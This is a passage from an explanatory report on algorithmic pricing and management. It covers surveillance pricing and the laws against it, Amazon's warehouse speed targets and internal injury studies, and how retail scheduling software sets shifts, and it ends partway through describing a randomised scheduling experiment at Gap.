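On October 28, 2026, the FTC opened a wider inquiry into personalised prices and pay (FTC, 2026, press release). It ordered Instacart, DoorDash, Uber, Lyft, Walmart, Target and three airlines to hand over information about how they set prices and, where relevant, what they offer gig workers (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The companies have 45 days from receiving the order to respond, so their answers are due around the middle of December. The FTC is using a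 power to study markets and has not found that any of the nine broke the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

DoorDash announced a plan to buy Instacart for about $17 billion just as the inquiry began, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*. If the deal goes ahead, some shoppers will have one fewer competing service to switch to when a test raises their prices.

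The FTC's $60 million settlement with Instacart in December 2025 concerned fees and memberships, not price tests. The FTC alleged that Instacart had advertised free delivery and then charged service fees, and had enrolled people in a paid membership after a free trial without properly telling them. Instacart did not admit liability. According to its quarterly filing, settlement talks began in July 2025, two months before the volunteers collected their screenshots.

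### When the price depends on the buyer

Surveillance pricing could draw on a shopper's location, purchases, browsing history, type of phone or even battery level. There is little public evidence of how often supermarkets do this. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) gives examples from other businesses. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit in which Californian prosecutors accused it of showing people in its car parks lower prices than people inside its stores. A San Francisco journalist found that changing a browser's location to Phoenix or the Midwest lowered the price of the same New York hotel rooms.

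The best evidence on what personal prices do to customers comes from a field experiment in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023). It was run with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, whose customers were businesses advertising jobs. The company quoted customers randomly chosen prices. Dubé and Misra then used machine learning to estimate how sensitivity to price varied with what the company knew about each customer, calculated a price for each one, and tested those prices in the field.

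For every $100 in profit the company earned at its original price, the best single price would have earned $155 and personal prices $186. Nearly two-thirds of the gain would therefore have come from a better single price, which the company could find with a random test and no personal data. A ban on surveillance pricing would still allow that part of the gain, even though customers pay for it when the better price is higher.

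Total consumer surplus fell under personal prices, but more than 60 percent of customers benefited. An invented example shows how both can be true. Ten people are interested in a bag of coffee that costs a shop $4, and the shop sets prices in whole dollars. If it charges everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $9. Then it gets data that identify the four keenest buyers but do not distinguish between the other six.

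| Shoppers | Most each would pay | Surplus each at $9 | Personal price | Surplus each at the personal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7.50 | $0, since they don't buy | $7 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $9 | $0 | $7 | $2 |
| 4 | $12 | $3 | $12 | $0 |

Six of the ten shoppers gain, but total consumer surplus falls from $12 to $7.50. The shop's profit rises from $35 to $50. Profit and consumer surplus together rise by $10.50, because three people who would have gone without coffee now buy it. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether one counts everyone's dollars equally, including the shop's, or counts only the shoppers'.

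Dubé and Misra add that consumer welfare may rise under some measures that give more weight to people who are worse off. In the coffee example, six people gain a total of $7.50 and four lose a total of $12, so welfare would rise only if a dollar were worth more than 1.6 times as much to the six as to the four. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that personal prices can make the distribution fairer in this way because price-sensitive customers often have lower incomes. It says personalised pricing mostly takes the form of discounts for people the shop would otherwise lose.

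But people may also accept a high price because they have no good alternative. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* describes a neighbourhood with poor public transport and few grocers, where people might keep ordering deliveries even if they cost more. It also describes a parent who buys baby products online in the middle of the night and chooses rush delivery. A shop could infer that the parent has no time to compare prices, and so not offer them a discount on nappies.

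An experiment with businesses that are hiring can't show which pattern is more common among grocery shoppers. That depends on whether the data mainly reflect shoppers' income or their lack of alternatives. If they mainly reflect a lack of alternatives, shoppers who are already badly served would lose the most from personal prices.

Limiting the data companies may use does not reliably help customers either. In the working-paper version of their study, Dubé and Misra (2017) simulated giving the company more or less detailed data. Consumer surplus did not consistently rise or fall as the data became more detailed, so removing some kinds of data could leave customers worse off.

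### Kroger's coupons

A supermarket can also personalise what people pay by giving them different discounts. In the coffee example, the shop could list the bag at $12 and send a $5 coupon to the six less keen shoppers. Everybody would pay the same as they did under personal prices, but the shop could truthfully say that it had one shelf price and that nobody paid more than that.

This is why it is hard to resolve the dispute over whether Kroger uses surveillance pricing. Smalley reports that advocates have long accused the company of it and that Kroger denies it. A 2025 Consumer Reports investigation of Kroger's loyalty programme found that the company tracks what members buy and how they behave, and sells the data to other companies for targeted advertising. Groundwork Collaborative compares the personalised coupons described in that investigation to the offers Instacart can show on the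 screens of its smart shopping trolleys, based on a customer's location in the store and shopping history.

Kroger's denial and Consumer Reports' findings could both be right if Kroger personalises coupons but not shelf prices. To learn whether shoppers lose, researchers would need to know what Kroger would charge without the coupons. If shelf prices would stay the same, the coupons benefit those who receive them. If Kroger would lower shelf prices for everybody, people who don't get the coupons are paying more because of them. Shoppers could lose overall, since *Coarse Personalization* found that customers as a group did better with one promotion for everybody than with targeted ones.

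### Do electronic shelf labels matter?

Electronic shelf labels are small screens that replace paper price tags. They usually show the same price to everybody in the aisle, so they are mainly a tool for dynamic pricing. Changing a paper label takes an employee's time, while a store can change thousands of electronic ones from a computer. None of the five stores in the Instacart study had electronic labels at the time, so the labels can't explain the price gaps in that study.

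Critics worry about surge pricing, which means briefly raising prices when demand is high. A shop could raise the price of ice cream on a hot afternoon, or of bottled water before a storm. It could also cut the price of yoghurt every few hours as its use-by date approaches, which would help shoppers and reduce waste. Suppose ice cream goes from $5 to $6 for three hours and 40 people buy it, while 60 people get $1 off yoghurt that evening. Shoppers save $20 overall, ignoring those put off by the higher price of ice cream. But cheaper yoghurt would do little for someone who needed bottled water before the storm.

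Digital labels make brief price rises and cuts cheaper to carry out. To measure the labels' effect, researchers need to compare how often prices briefly rise and fall in stores before and after the labels arrive, and in similar stores that keep paper labels. Knowing that a chain can change prices quickly is not enough to establish that effect. Smalley reports that Kroger has confirmed using digital tags to change prices quickly but denies basing the changes on personal data.

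A New Jersey law signed on July 23, 2026 stops stores from introducing new electronic shelf labels for a year while a state agency studies their impact (PYMNTS, 2026, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*). Stores may keep the labels they already have, which should make before-and-after comparisons possible for those stores. New York's legislators left digital price tags legal in the bill they passed in June (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*).

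### Maryland's law and the argument over discounts

Maryland was the first American state to restrict surveillance pricing of food. Governor Wes Moore signed the law on April 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 1 (Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, 2026, *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing in the Food Industry*). It prohibits food delivery services and food shops of at least 15,000 square feet from using personal data to charge an individual a higher price. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for repeat violations. Only the state attorney general's office can enforce the law, so shoppers can't sue under it.

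The law still allows promotions, temporary discounts, and benefits from loyalty programmes that anyone can join. Shops may also charge people different prices when the costs of serving them differ, or when customers agree to give personal data in exchange for a price. Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food-Sector Personalized Pricing Law* says legislators limited the law's scope to avoid disrupting the industry.

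Consumer Reports (2026) objected that industry-backed changes had left the law with too many loopholes and weak enforcement, and that it was unlikely to protect people. Loyalty discounts may be one such loophole. In the coffee example, a shop that cannot legally charge four people $12 while charging everyone else $7 may still be able to list the coffee at $12 and offer the others $5 off through its loyalty programme.

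Businesses have the opposite worry, which they expressed most clearly when they opposed a broader bill in Colorado. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026) argues that the bill defined surveillance data so widely that it could cover ordinary pricing practices that customers like. Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on June 2. In a letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026), he supported targeting unfairly high prices but said that many people would lose discounts under the bill. EPIC, a privacy organisation that had testified in favour of the bill, replies in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill exempted a long list of discounts.

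Both sides have a point, because a law that allows every personalised discount would allow most of what it was meant to ban, while a law that allows none would take cheap coffee away from the six people who benefit from it. One compromise would be to permit only discounts that anyone can get by meeting published conditions, such as being a student or buying two. A shop could still charge less to groups that tend to have less money, but it could not quietly work out the most each person will pay.

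### Disclosure in New York, and later bans

New York began by requiring businesses to disclose personalised prices. Since November 2025, those that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price have had to display, in capital letters, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The rule covers many kinds of business besides food shops, but it doesn't stop any of them from personalising prices.

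The sentence gives shoppers very little to act on. As Groundwork Collaborative points out, shoppers can't learn from it which data the company used or whether the data raised or lowered their price. Someone who sees it beside a $6 box of cereal doesn't know whether other people are paying $5 or $7. A notice would be much more useful if it included the price the company would charge without using personal data. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has also complained that Instacart put its disclosure on a page that customers could reach only by clicking on fine print.

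New York's legislature has since passed a ban, the One Fair Price Act. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it would prohibit businesses from using data such as purchase history, location and income to set individual prices. Businesses could still use dynamic pricing algorithms that do not rely on personal data, with a disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026 to act on the bill and had not signed it by mid-November.

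Several US states moved faster. On June 4, Connecticut's governor signed a surveillance pricing ban that applies to all retailers, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way* (2026). EPIC's *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) considers it stronger than Maryland's in both scope and enforcement. New Jersey's July law also bans using personal information to charge shoppers different prices for identical products. In California, a bill passed both houses but missed the deadline for a final vote, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*.

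Seattle adopted a ban covering groceries in October, and New York City's council approved one by 44 votes to 5 on November 12. Smalley reports that the New York City bill sets fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exempts genuine discounts and loyalty programmes. The council kept two loopholes that Consumer Reports had asked it to remove. Shops could still use customers' locations to adjust prices to local supply and demand, and use their shopping history to offer them different discounts.

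Most of these laws probably would not have stopped the Instacart tests that did much to prompt them. The laws restrict the use of personal data, and Instacart says it assigned prices at random. To stop random tests, a legislature would have to require one price for everybody at a given store and time, which would also prevent tests that lead to price cuts. It could instead let shops test prices but require them to charge every participant the lowest price in the test at checkout. Shops would still learn how many people were willing to buy at each price, though shoppers who knew the rule might stop taking the displayed price seriously.

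## How do speed targets affect warehouse workers?

Speed targets can affect workers' health as well as their pay. The most detailed public evidence concerns Amazon, which employed more than 740,000 people in over 1,000 American warehouses in 2023. In December 2024, majority staff on the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* after an 18-month investigation. The report draws on interviews with 135 workers and on Amazon's own studies of speed and injury.

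It is a partisan document. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) calls it full of "innuendo, hearsay, and misrepresentations", and Amazon points out that the 135 people interviewed are a tiny part of its American workforce, about 1 in 6,000. The bigger problem is that the staff asked workers to come forward, and people with a painful story are more likely to do so. The interviews therefore show how the system can work but not how many people it hurts. The internal studies are better evidence because Amazon's own analysts wrote them, though the company handed over only eight documents about them.

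### Rates, seconds and idle minutes

Amazon measures work at computerised stations in several ways. The examples in the table come from the Senate HELP Committee's interviews and documents.

| Measure | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Tasks completed per hour | Up to 350 for putting items away, 450 for picking them and 600 for sealing small packages |
| Takt time | Average seconds between scans | 13 seconds for one worker, 7 for another |
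| Unknown idle time | Time away from the station software, or inactive at the station, without an accepted reason | A written warning for 34 minutes |

A rate of 600 packages an hour means one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. For the worker with the 13-second target, time lost to toilet trips and machine faults counts towards his average. If he normally takes 12 seconds, a five-minute interruption uses up all the time he saves in an hour.

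In December 2023, a worker in Washington State received a written warning after 48 minutes of idle time. The worker explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued the warning for the other 34.

Amazon has said repeatedly that it has no fixed quotas. The Senate staff consider this evasive wording, because one of Amazon's audit forms lists the goal of 250 items an hour as something a worker should know. Amazon replies that it has performance expectations, as any business does, and that it bases them on what the team at a site is achieving, adjusted for factors such as the season. Both sides therefore agree that a standard exists, and whether it is called a quota matters mainly for the laws that regulate quotas.

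### Why somebody is always too slow

Every week Amazon compares each eligible worker's speed with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5 percent may receive a write-up, and repeated write-ups lead to dismissal, although Amazon says this happens to very few people. In 2020 the system flagged only those who also worked at half the expected rate or less. The Senate HELP Committee could not determine whether that condition still applies.

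The condition makes a big difference. Suppose it is removed and 100 pickers are equally good, so that luck decides who is slowest each week. Each picker then has a 5 percent chance of landing in the bottom five in any week and a 93 percent chance of landing there at least once in a year. In practice some people are consistently slower, so they would be in the bottom five more often. Working faster can't solve the problem for the group. If everybody speeds up by 10 percent, five people are still at the bottom, and the faster pace can become the new expectation.

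Amazon presents its method of setting speed targets as a safeguard, because workers have to match only what the vast majority of their team is already doing. The team's current pace is good evidence that people can work that fast for a week, but much weaker evidence that their backs can stand it for several years, especially if they are working that fast because they fear a write-up.

Workers told the Senate staff that they get no bonus for meeting the rate. The rate therefore looks more like the threat than the bonus in the multitask model, in which a picker gives up care to gain speed. Some workers said they saved time by not using ladders or by lifting heavy items alone. Some warehouses also offer small prizes for speed, which is against company policy. Some have games on workstation screens that progress as people work faster. According to an internal audit tool, the games raised productivity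 by 20 percent. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not intended to make people work faster.

### What Project Soteria found

Injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell to 40 percent below their 2019 level when the pandemic began. In 2020 the company set up Project Soteria to find out why. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Its 42 variables included orders, staffing, write-ups, injury history and the weight people lifted.

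Amazon had relaxed several rules at almost the same time. In early March it stopped monitoring rates and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. About two weeks later it paused automatic write-ups for slow work and errors. The Soteria team concluded that the pause had helped reduce injuries.

According to documents in the Senate HELP Committee's report, the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted correlated most strongly with injury. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed and more than doubled after a second or a final warning. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal caused this.

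An injury could also lead to a write-up, rather than result from it. A worker with a sore shoulder may slow down, get a write-up for being slow and report the injury a week later.

The team also found that each extra 15 hours of flexible time (holiday or other time off, paid or unpaid) lowered an average full-time worker's likelihood of reporting an injury by 15 percent. Part of that drop may be injuries that went unreported, because someone with a stiff back and time off to spare can rest at home and never mention it. Even so, workers are better off if they can rest a strain at home before work makes it worse.

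Soteria's estimates are probably rough, because they are inconsistent. It predicted that cutting unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26 would raise reported injuries by 25 percent, but its 15 percent figure implies a rise of about 16 percent for the same 14-hour cut.

The pandemic is the biggest difficulty in interpreting Soteria's findings. It may have changed what customers ordered, who came to work and how willing workers were to visit a first-aid room in the same weeks that Amazon relaxed its rules. Austin Nichols, an economist at Amazon, later testified that Soteria had not properly controlled for other factors, and he disputed that the pause had reduced injuries. Managers also issued more write-ups for attendance, behaviour and safety during the pause, so workers still faced the threat of discipline.

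### From fewer injuries to faster picking

The Soteria team first asked Amazon to keep the pause while it studied write-ups further and to test more flexible time off at some sites. Senior leaders refused both requests. According to the team's August 2020 report, the leaders preferred more detailed recommendations that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity and the ability to deliver on time".

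When Amazon resumed automatic write-ups in October 2020, it did adopt one of the team's suggestions and limited them to the slowest 3 percent of workers. It later went back to 5 percent.

In the August report, the team also set out to find the highest work rate that would keep the likelihood of injury below a set level, which it called the "injury-productivity trade-off". The goal had been to reduce injuries, but the team now treated them as a guardrail metric, which only has to stay within a limit. This is a large change, because a limit set at the current level would allow as many injuries as already happen.

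The team calculated that Amazon could raise the rate for pickers in robotic warehouses from 282 items an hour to 341, or by 21 percent, without causing more injuries, but only if it made seven other changes. These included increasing unpaid time off by more than 600 percent and filling every post, which meant 26 percent more staff than usual. Amazon would also have to issue far more write-ups, although the same report linked write-ups to injuries.

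Presumably the model allowed this because it predicted that extra rest and staff would prevent enough injuries to offset the harm from faster work and more discipline. Amazon had probably never tried such a combination, so there was little reason to trust the prediction. A similar calculation for packers was unworkable for three common packing jobs. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the higher rates.

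Amazon calls Soteria an outdated and inaccurate document that it never used, and says its economists found the analysis flawed. The economists may be right about the analysis, but they reviewed it in 2022. According to Soteria's own report, leaders had already objected in 2020, and their objection was about productivity.

### The dispute over speed and "frailty"

In 2021 Amazon's Soteria team tried job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State, with pickers spending at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Initial results showed half as many musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints, nerves and tendons, such as back strains). The average picking rate at first dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. The pilot covered only one warehouse for about three months, so the result needed repeating. Amazon says it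 has since introduced some job rotation, though the Senate staff could not tell whether the pilot led to it.

The Soteria team next proposed slowing down the robots. In robotic warehouses, robots bring containers of goods to the worker, often one straight after another. The team suggested a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container, which would give workers short rests and reduce the number of movements they make in a shift.

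Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check Soteria's data, and it found no statistically significant sign that speed caused injuries. In its analysis, people who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might have more "frailty", meaning they were intrinsically more likely to be injured.

Core AI acknowledges a serious problem with this comparison in its own report. It matched injuries with workers' speed on the same day and couldn't follow anyone over time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people who pick 250 items an hour strain a shoulder, slow to 100 an hour and report the injury a week later. The data will show 20 injuries among slow workers and none among fast ones, even if speed caused all 20. One Pennsylvania worker told the Senate HELP Committee that he went from 212 picks an hour to 55 after hurting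 his shoulder.

Core AI also had data only on how fast people worked, not on how fast Amazon expected them to. Its results therefore don't show that speed targets are safe, because a skilled picker may reach 250 comfortably while a less skilled one gets hurt rushing towards the same target. Soteria's finding about write-ups has a similar weakness, since an unreported injury could also explain it, but that error would make speed pressure look more dangerous than it is.

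Another internal study, from 2022, was also inconclusive. It found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in robotic warehouses, but little or none in several other types of building.

Amazon could have settled much of this by adding the gap at a random half of its stations and counting injuries. Core AI recommended against running Soteria's pilot, and Amazon dropped it. Instead, Amazon tested short safety meetings every two weeks, rather than every four, for people in their first six months, and concluded that the extra meetings reduced musculoskeletal injuries.

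### A limit of 1,940 picks

Around 2021 a separate team, working on Project Elderwand, studied how many times a picker in a robotic warehouse can repeat the same movement before it strains the lower back too much. The team set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker was doing 2,398 a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

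Elderwand estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent. The limit would cut the average number of picks by exactly the same percentage, so the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to picks. But Elderwand also found that each extra 100 picks raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. On that basis, going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 would cut the risk by only about 3 or 4 percent. The strain on workers' backs may be a good reason for a limit, but the number of injuries it would prevent is much less certain than the 19.1 percent suggests.

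The limit would also be expensive, because Amazon would need about 24 percent more picking hours to handle the same orders. An average picker would reach the limit after just over seven hours of work.

To enforce the limit, the team proposed adapting software that already suggested short breaks so that it would stop assigning work to people working too fast. Amazon approved a small trial. According to the planning document, the trial would measure disruption to operations and would be too small to detect an effect on injuries.

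Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. But ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* notes that the company gave the Senate committee "technical reasons" involving the software. An Amazon witness had testified that the software couldn't enforce the limit. That is a reason to enforce the limit another way, such as by lowering expected rates or moving people to other jobs partway through a shift, but it doesn't show whether 1,940 is the right limit. The pickers Senate staff interviewed all had expected rates above the limit, in some cases 350 an hour.

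Amazon did make other changes, including to its software, which now directs workers to pick and store products between mid-thigh and shoulder height where possible. The company says this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent and on the shoulder by 7 percent. Optimisation helps workers here because the software factors in strain when assigning storage locations.

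### Comparing injury rates

American employers must record certain work injuries, including those that lead to time off, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. The table shows these recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. The Senate HELP Committee calculated Amazon's rate from the company's filings with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The comparison figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

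| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with at least 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon says it prefers this comparison because the buildings it includes average 1,400 workers. The Senate staff object that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses in the data had more than 1,000 workers. They prefer the average for warehouses of every size, which was 4.8 in 2023.

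A bigger problem is that Amazon employs nearly 80 percent of the people who work in American warehouses of that size, so the average it compares itself with is largely its own. Suppose Amazon's injury rate were 6 and everybody else's were 3. The average would be 5.4, and Amazon would seem only 11 percent worse than average despite having twice its rivals' rate. When the staff removed Amazon from the industry figures, its rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023. Some of that gap could come from the size of Amazon's buildings or from other firms recording fewer of their injuries.

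Amazon adds that its delivery operations, which belong to a different industry category, had a rate of 6.3 in 2023 against an average of 9.7. These figures help show how dangerous Amazon is as an employer overall, but they don't measure the danger in its warehouses.

Amazon also argues that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as deliveries got faster, whereas by its count, recordable injuries fell by 28 percent between 2019 and 2023. But the rate in 2019 was 24 percent higher than in 2017, and measured from 2017, the fall is about 10 percent. The company itself attributes faster delivery to storing products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If so, delivery times are poor evidence of the effect of making pickers work faster.

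### How a first-aid room can lower the injury rate

An injury rate is also a metric, and a warehouse can lower it without making anyone safer. For example, if 1,000 full-time workers suffer 60 injuries a year that need a doctor, the recordable rate is 6 per 100 workers. If the first-aid room treats 15 of the injured workers with ice and painkillers and never refers them to a doctor, the rate may fall to 4.5, although just as many people are hurt and 15 of them get worse care.

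Many Amazon warehouses have on-site first-aid rooms, formerly called AMCARE. OSHA's guidance says that treating the same injury repeatedly counts as medical care, even if each visit involves only first aid. But a safety specialist told the Senate HELP Committee that staff were supposed to do everything they could to keep workers from seeing a doctor and injuries from becoming recordable.

An injury also becomes recordable if the worker stays on light duty after the day it happens, but light duty on that day alone doesn't make it recordable. A 2022 Amazon slide appears to encourage staff to use light duty on that day only.

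Inspectors have found gaps in warehouse injury records. OSHA identified 11 injuries that a New York warehouse had failed to record in a month and a half. At a Texas warehouse, Amazon had classed only 7 percent of 476 injuries as recordable. OSHA thought the site's rate suspiciously low compared with similar workplaces, though many of the other injuries may have been small cuts. The Senate staff counted at least 20 Amazon sites with record-keeping violations since 2022.

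Amazon denies hiding injuries or delaying treatment. It says that employees can seek outside care whenever they want and that OSHA found only small clerical errors. Engadget's *Senate probe* reports that the Department of Justice was also investigating whether the company under-reports injuries.

Light duty could also help explain Amazon's most impressive safety figure, a 75 percent fall since 2019 in injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least a day. A worker with a bad back who spends a week dusting shelves has not missed a day, so the injury is left out of that figure. It still counts as a recordable injury, and the rate of recordable injuries fell by much less. Light duty may suit workers who would otherwise lose pay, but the 75 percent fall does not reliably show how many serious injuries Amazon has prevented.

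### What regulators could prove

Washington State brought the most direct legal test of whether Amazon's pace of work is dangerous. Its Department of Labor & Industries issued four citations covering three sites in 2021 and 2022, and classed the last, at a warehouse in Kent, as a wilful violation. The department's *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* suggested remedies including adjustable platforms, powered equipment for heavy pallets and a safe pace for each process. The Columbian reports a later citation over how quickly delivery drivers had to load vans at a site in Sumner.

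In July 2024 Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four citations against Amazon, finding that the company had a robust safety programme and that the department had not persuasively linked high injury rates to specific jobs. The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that the state's appeals board let the ruling stand in October and that the department planned to go to a higher court. The department said none of its earlier cases had involved injuries on nearly this scale.

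The ruling deserves weight because the judge heard weeks of testimony from both sides, including criticism of Soteria. But the department had to prove that particular jobs at particular sites were hazardous, and its failure to do so does not prove that the pace is safe. Likewise, a high injury rate across a company does not prove that speed causes the injuries.

Later in 2024 Amazon settled with OSHA. By Amazon's account, the agency withdrew nine of ten citations about physical strain, and the company accepted one about how workers in Illinois handled televisions. Amazon agreed to keep its existing safety policies and training but did not have to introduce new controls. OSHA also dropped a citation alleging that first-aid staff in New York failed to refer injured people to doctors.

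Even a successful citation gives a large company little financial reason to slow down. OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation was just over $16,000. If pickers cost $20 an hour, applying Elderwand's limit to two full-time pickers would cost about $19,000 a year in extra labour, though fewer injuries would offset some of that.

### Laws on quotas

In 2021, California became the first state to regulate these targets, after Amazon workers said they skipped toilet breaks or risked injury to keep up. By the end of 2024, four states required warehouse employers to tell workers about their quotas. Senators have proposed a national version, which Senator Markey's office (2024) says would also ban dangerously fast quotas.

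Washington State's law on warehouse quotas took effect in July 2024. Employers must describe each quota in writing, update the description whenever the quota changes, and leave enough time for breaks, toilet visits and the use of safety equipment. They cannot discipline anyone for missing a quota they did not properly disclose.

The supermarket chain Safeway was the first company Washington State cited under its warehouse quota law. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025), a Safeway distribution centre enforced frequently changing quotas, often by tracking workers' breaks and movements to the minute. The pace in the produce and perishables department required rapid heavy lifting. The state fined Safeway $26,700, and the company appealed.

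Laws like this are hard to apply to a system that ranks workers against each other. An employer can tell workers in advance that they must pick 250 items an hour, but not what speed will keep them out of the slowest 5 percent, because that depends on how fast their colleagues work that week. When California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its quotas in June 2024, the company again said that it does not have fixed quotas. A law that defines a quota as a fixed number could therefore miss much of the pressure on workers, and employers would find it harder to avoid a law that covers any speed comparison that can lead to discipline.

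There is little evidence yet on whether warehouse quota laws reduce injuries. Researchers could compare warehouses in states with these laws to similar warehouses elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Insurance claims or hospital visits would be a better measure than employers' injury records, since a company could respond to a quota law by treating more people in its first-aid room and recording fewer injuries.

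## What happens when software sets shifts, stock and supplier deadlines?

Scheduling software determines whether people get a shift at all, with the aim of paying for staff only when there are customers to serve. Retailers apply the same idea to the food in their stock rooms and the clothes they order from factories. In each case, the company saves money by giving up something it used to keep in reserve, but when a forecast is wrong, somebody bears the consequences, often a worker.

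### From a sales forecast to a shift

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how large retailers build a schedule. The finance department takes a shop's sales or customer numbers from the same week last year and adjusts them for trends and the weather. Software converts this forecast into hours of labour. It gives full-time staff their hours first, then divides the rest among part-timers based on when they say they can work. Part-timers usually offer more time than the shop needs, so the software gives many people a few hours each.

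The usual target is labour cost as a share of sales. Suppose a shop pays $16 an hour and aims for 16 percent. It expects to sell $4,000 of goods on Tuesday, so it can spend $640 on wages, or 40 hours. On Tuesday morning it rains, and the software cuts the forecast to $3,000. The target now allows only 30 hours, so the manager cancels one five-hour shift and sends two other people home two and a half hours early.

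| | Keep the original shifts | Cut hours to match sales |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Hours worked | 40 | 30 |
| Wages | $640 | $480 |
| Labour cost as a share of sales | 21.3% | 16% |
| Left after wages, if goods cost 60% of sales | $560 | $720 |

The shop saves $160, and three workers lose that amount between them. The one whose shift was cancelled loses $80 and may still have to pay a babysitter. On a busy day the manager will want ten extra hours, so average pay over a year may be no lower than with fixed shifts. But the workers now bear the risk of bad weather, which is harder for a cashier with one or two jobs than for a chain with hundreds of shops, which can offset poor sales in a rainy city with better sales in a sunny one.

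The same target explains why workers get short notice of their shifts. A sales forecast made two days ahead is more accurate than one made two weeks ahead, so a shop that waits can match staff hours to sales more closely. Some shops go further and schedule on-call shifts, which they confirm or cancel a few hours beforehand.

It also explains split shifts. If customers come from 11 to 2 and from 5 to 8, one continuous shift at $16 an hour costs the shop $144, while two three-hour shifts cost $96. The worker still gives up most of the day, and earns an average of $10.67 for each of the nine hours between first arriving and finally leaving.

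### How common unstable schedules are

The best data come from The Shift Project, which has surveyed more than 200,000 American hourly workers since 2016. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) gives the project's figures for workers in shops, restaurants, hotels and logistics between 2023 and 2025.

| Practice | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Regularly got less than two weeks' notice | 59% |
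| Had the timing of a shift changed | 63% |
| Worked a "clopening", closing at night and opening the next morning | 42% |
| Worked an on-call shift in the past month | 26% |
| Had a shift cancelled | 15% |

Nearly nine in ten workers had experienced at least one of these.

Workers with unstable schedules also report more psychological distress and hunger-related hardship, according to two earlier papers by Schneider and Harknett that Soon, a software vendor, summarises. In the first, a survey of 27,792 workers, 64 percent of those whose shifts had been cancelled reported psychological distress, compared with under half of the others (Soon's *What does a survey of 27,792 hourly workers say about unstable schedules* (2026)). In the second, the estimated likelihood of reporting hunger-related hardship rose from 23 percent for workers with the most predictable schedules to 50 percent for those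 with the least, after adjusting for wages, income and hours (Soon's *How steeply does hardship rise with schedule unpredictability?* (2026)).

These correlations don't show that schedules cause the whole gap. Employers who cancel shifts may also be worse employers in ways the surveys don't measure, and people in financial trouble may have to take whatever job they can get. The surveys also don't separate shifts set by software from shifts set by a disorganised manager.

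### The experiment at Gap

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. The clothing chain Gap let Williams and colleagues run one in 28 of its shops around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. Nineteen shops adopted more stable schedules and nine served as a comparison. Three of the nineteen had taken part in an earlier trial and stayed in the treatment group, so the researchers assigned only the other 25 shops at random.

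Just before the experiment began, Gap told all its American shops to publish schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts, so the experiment tested what further measures could add. Managers in the 19 shops tried to standardise shift start and end times and give each person similar shifts from week to week. They offered a core group of part-timers a loose guarantee of at least 20 hours a week. Staff could swap shifts through an app. Thirteen of the shops also received money for extra staff at times when the researchers thought the shops were losing sales. Gap's scheduling software ran as before, and managers often overrode it.

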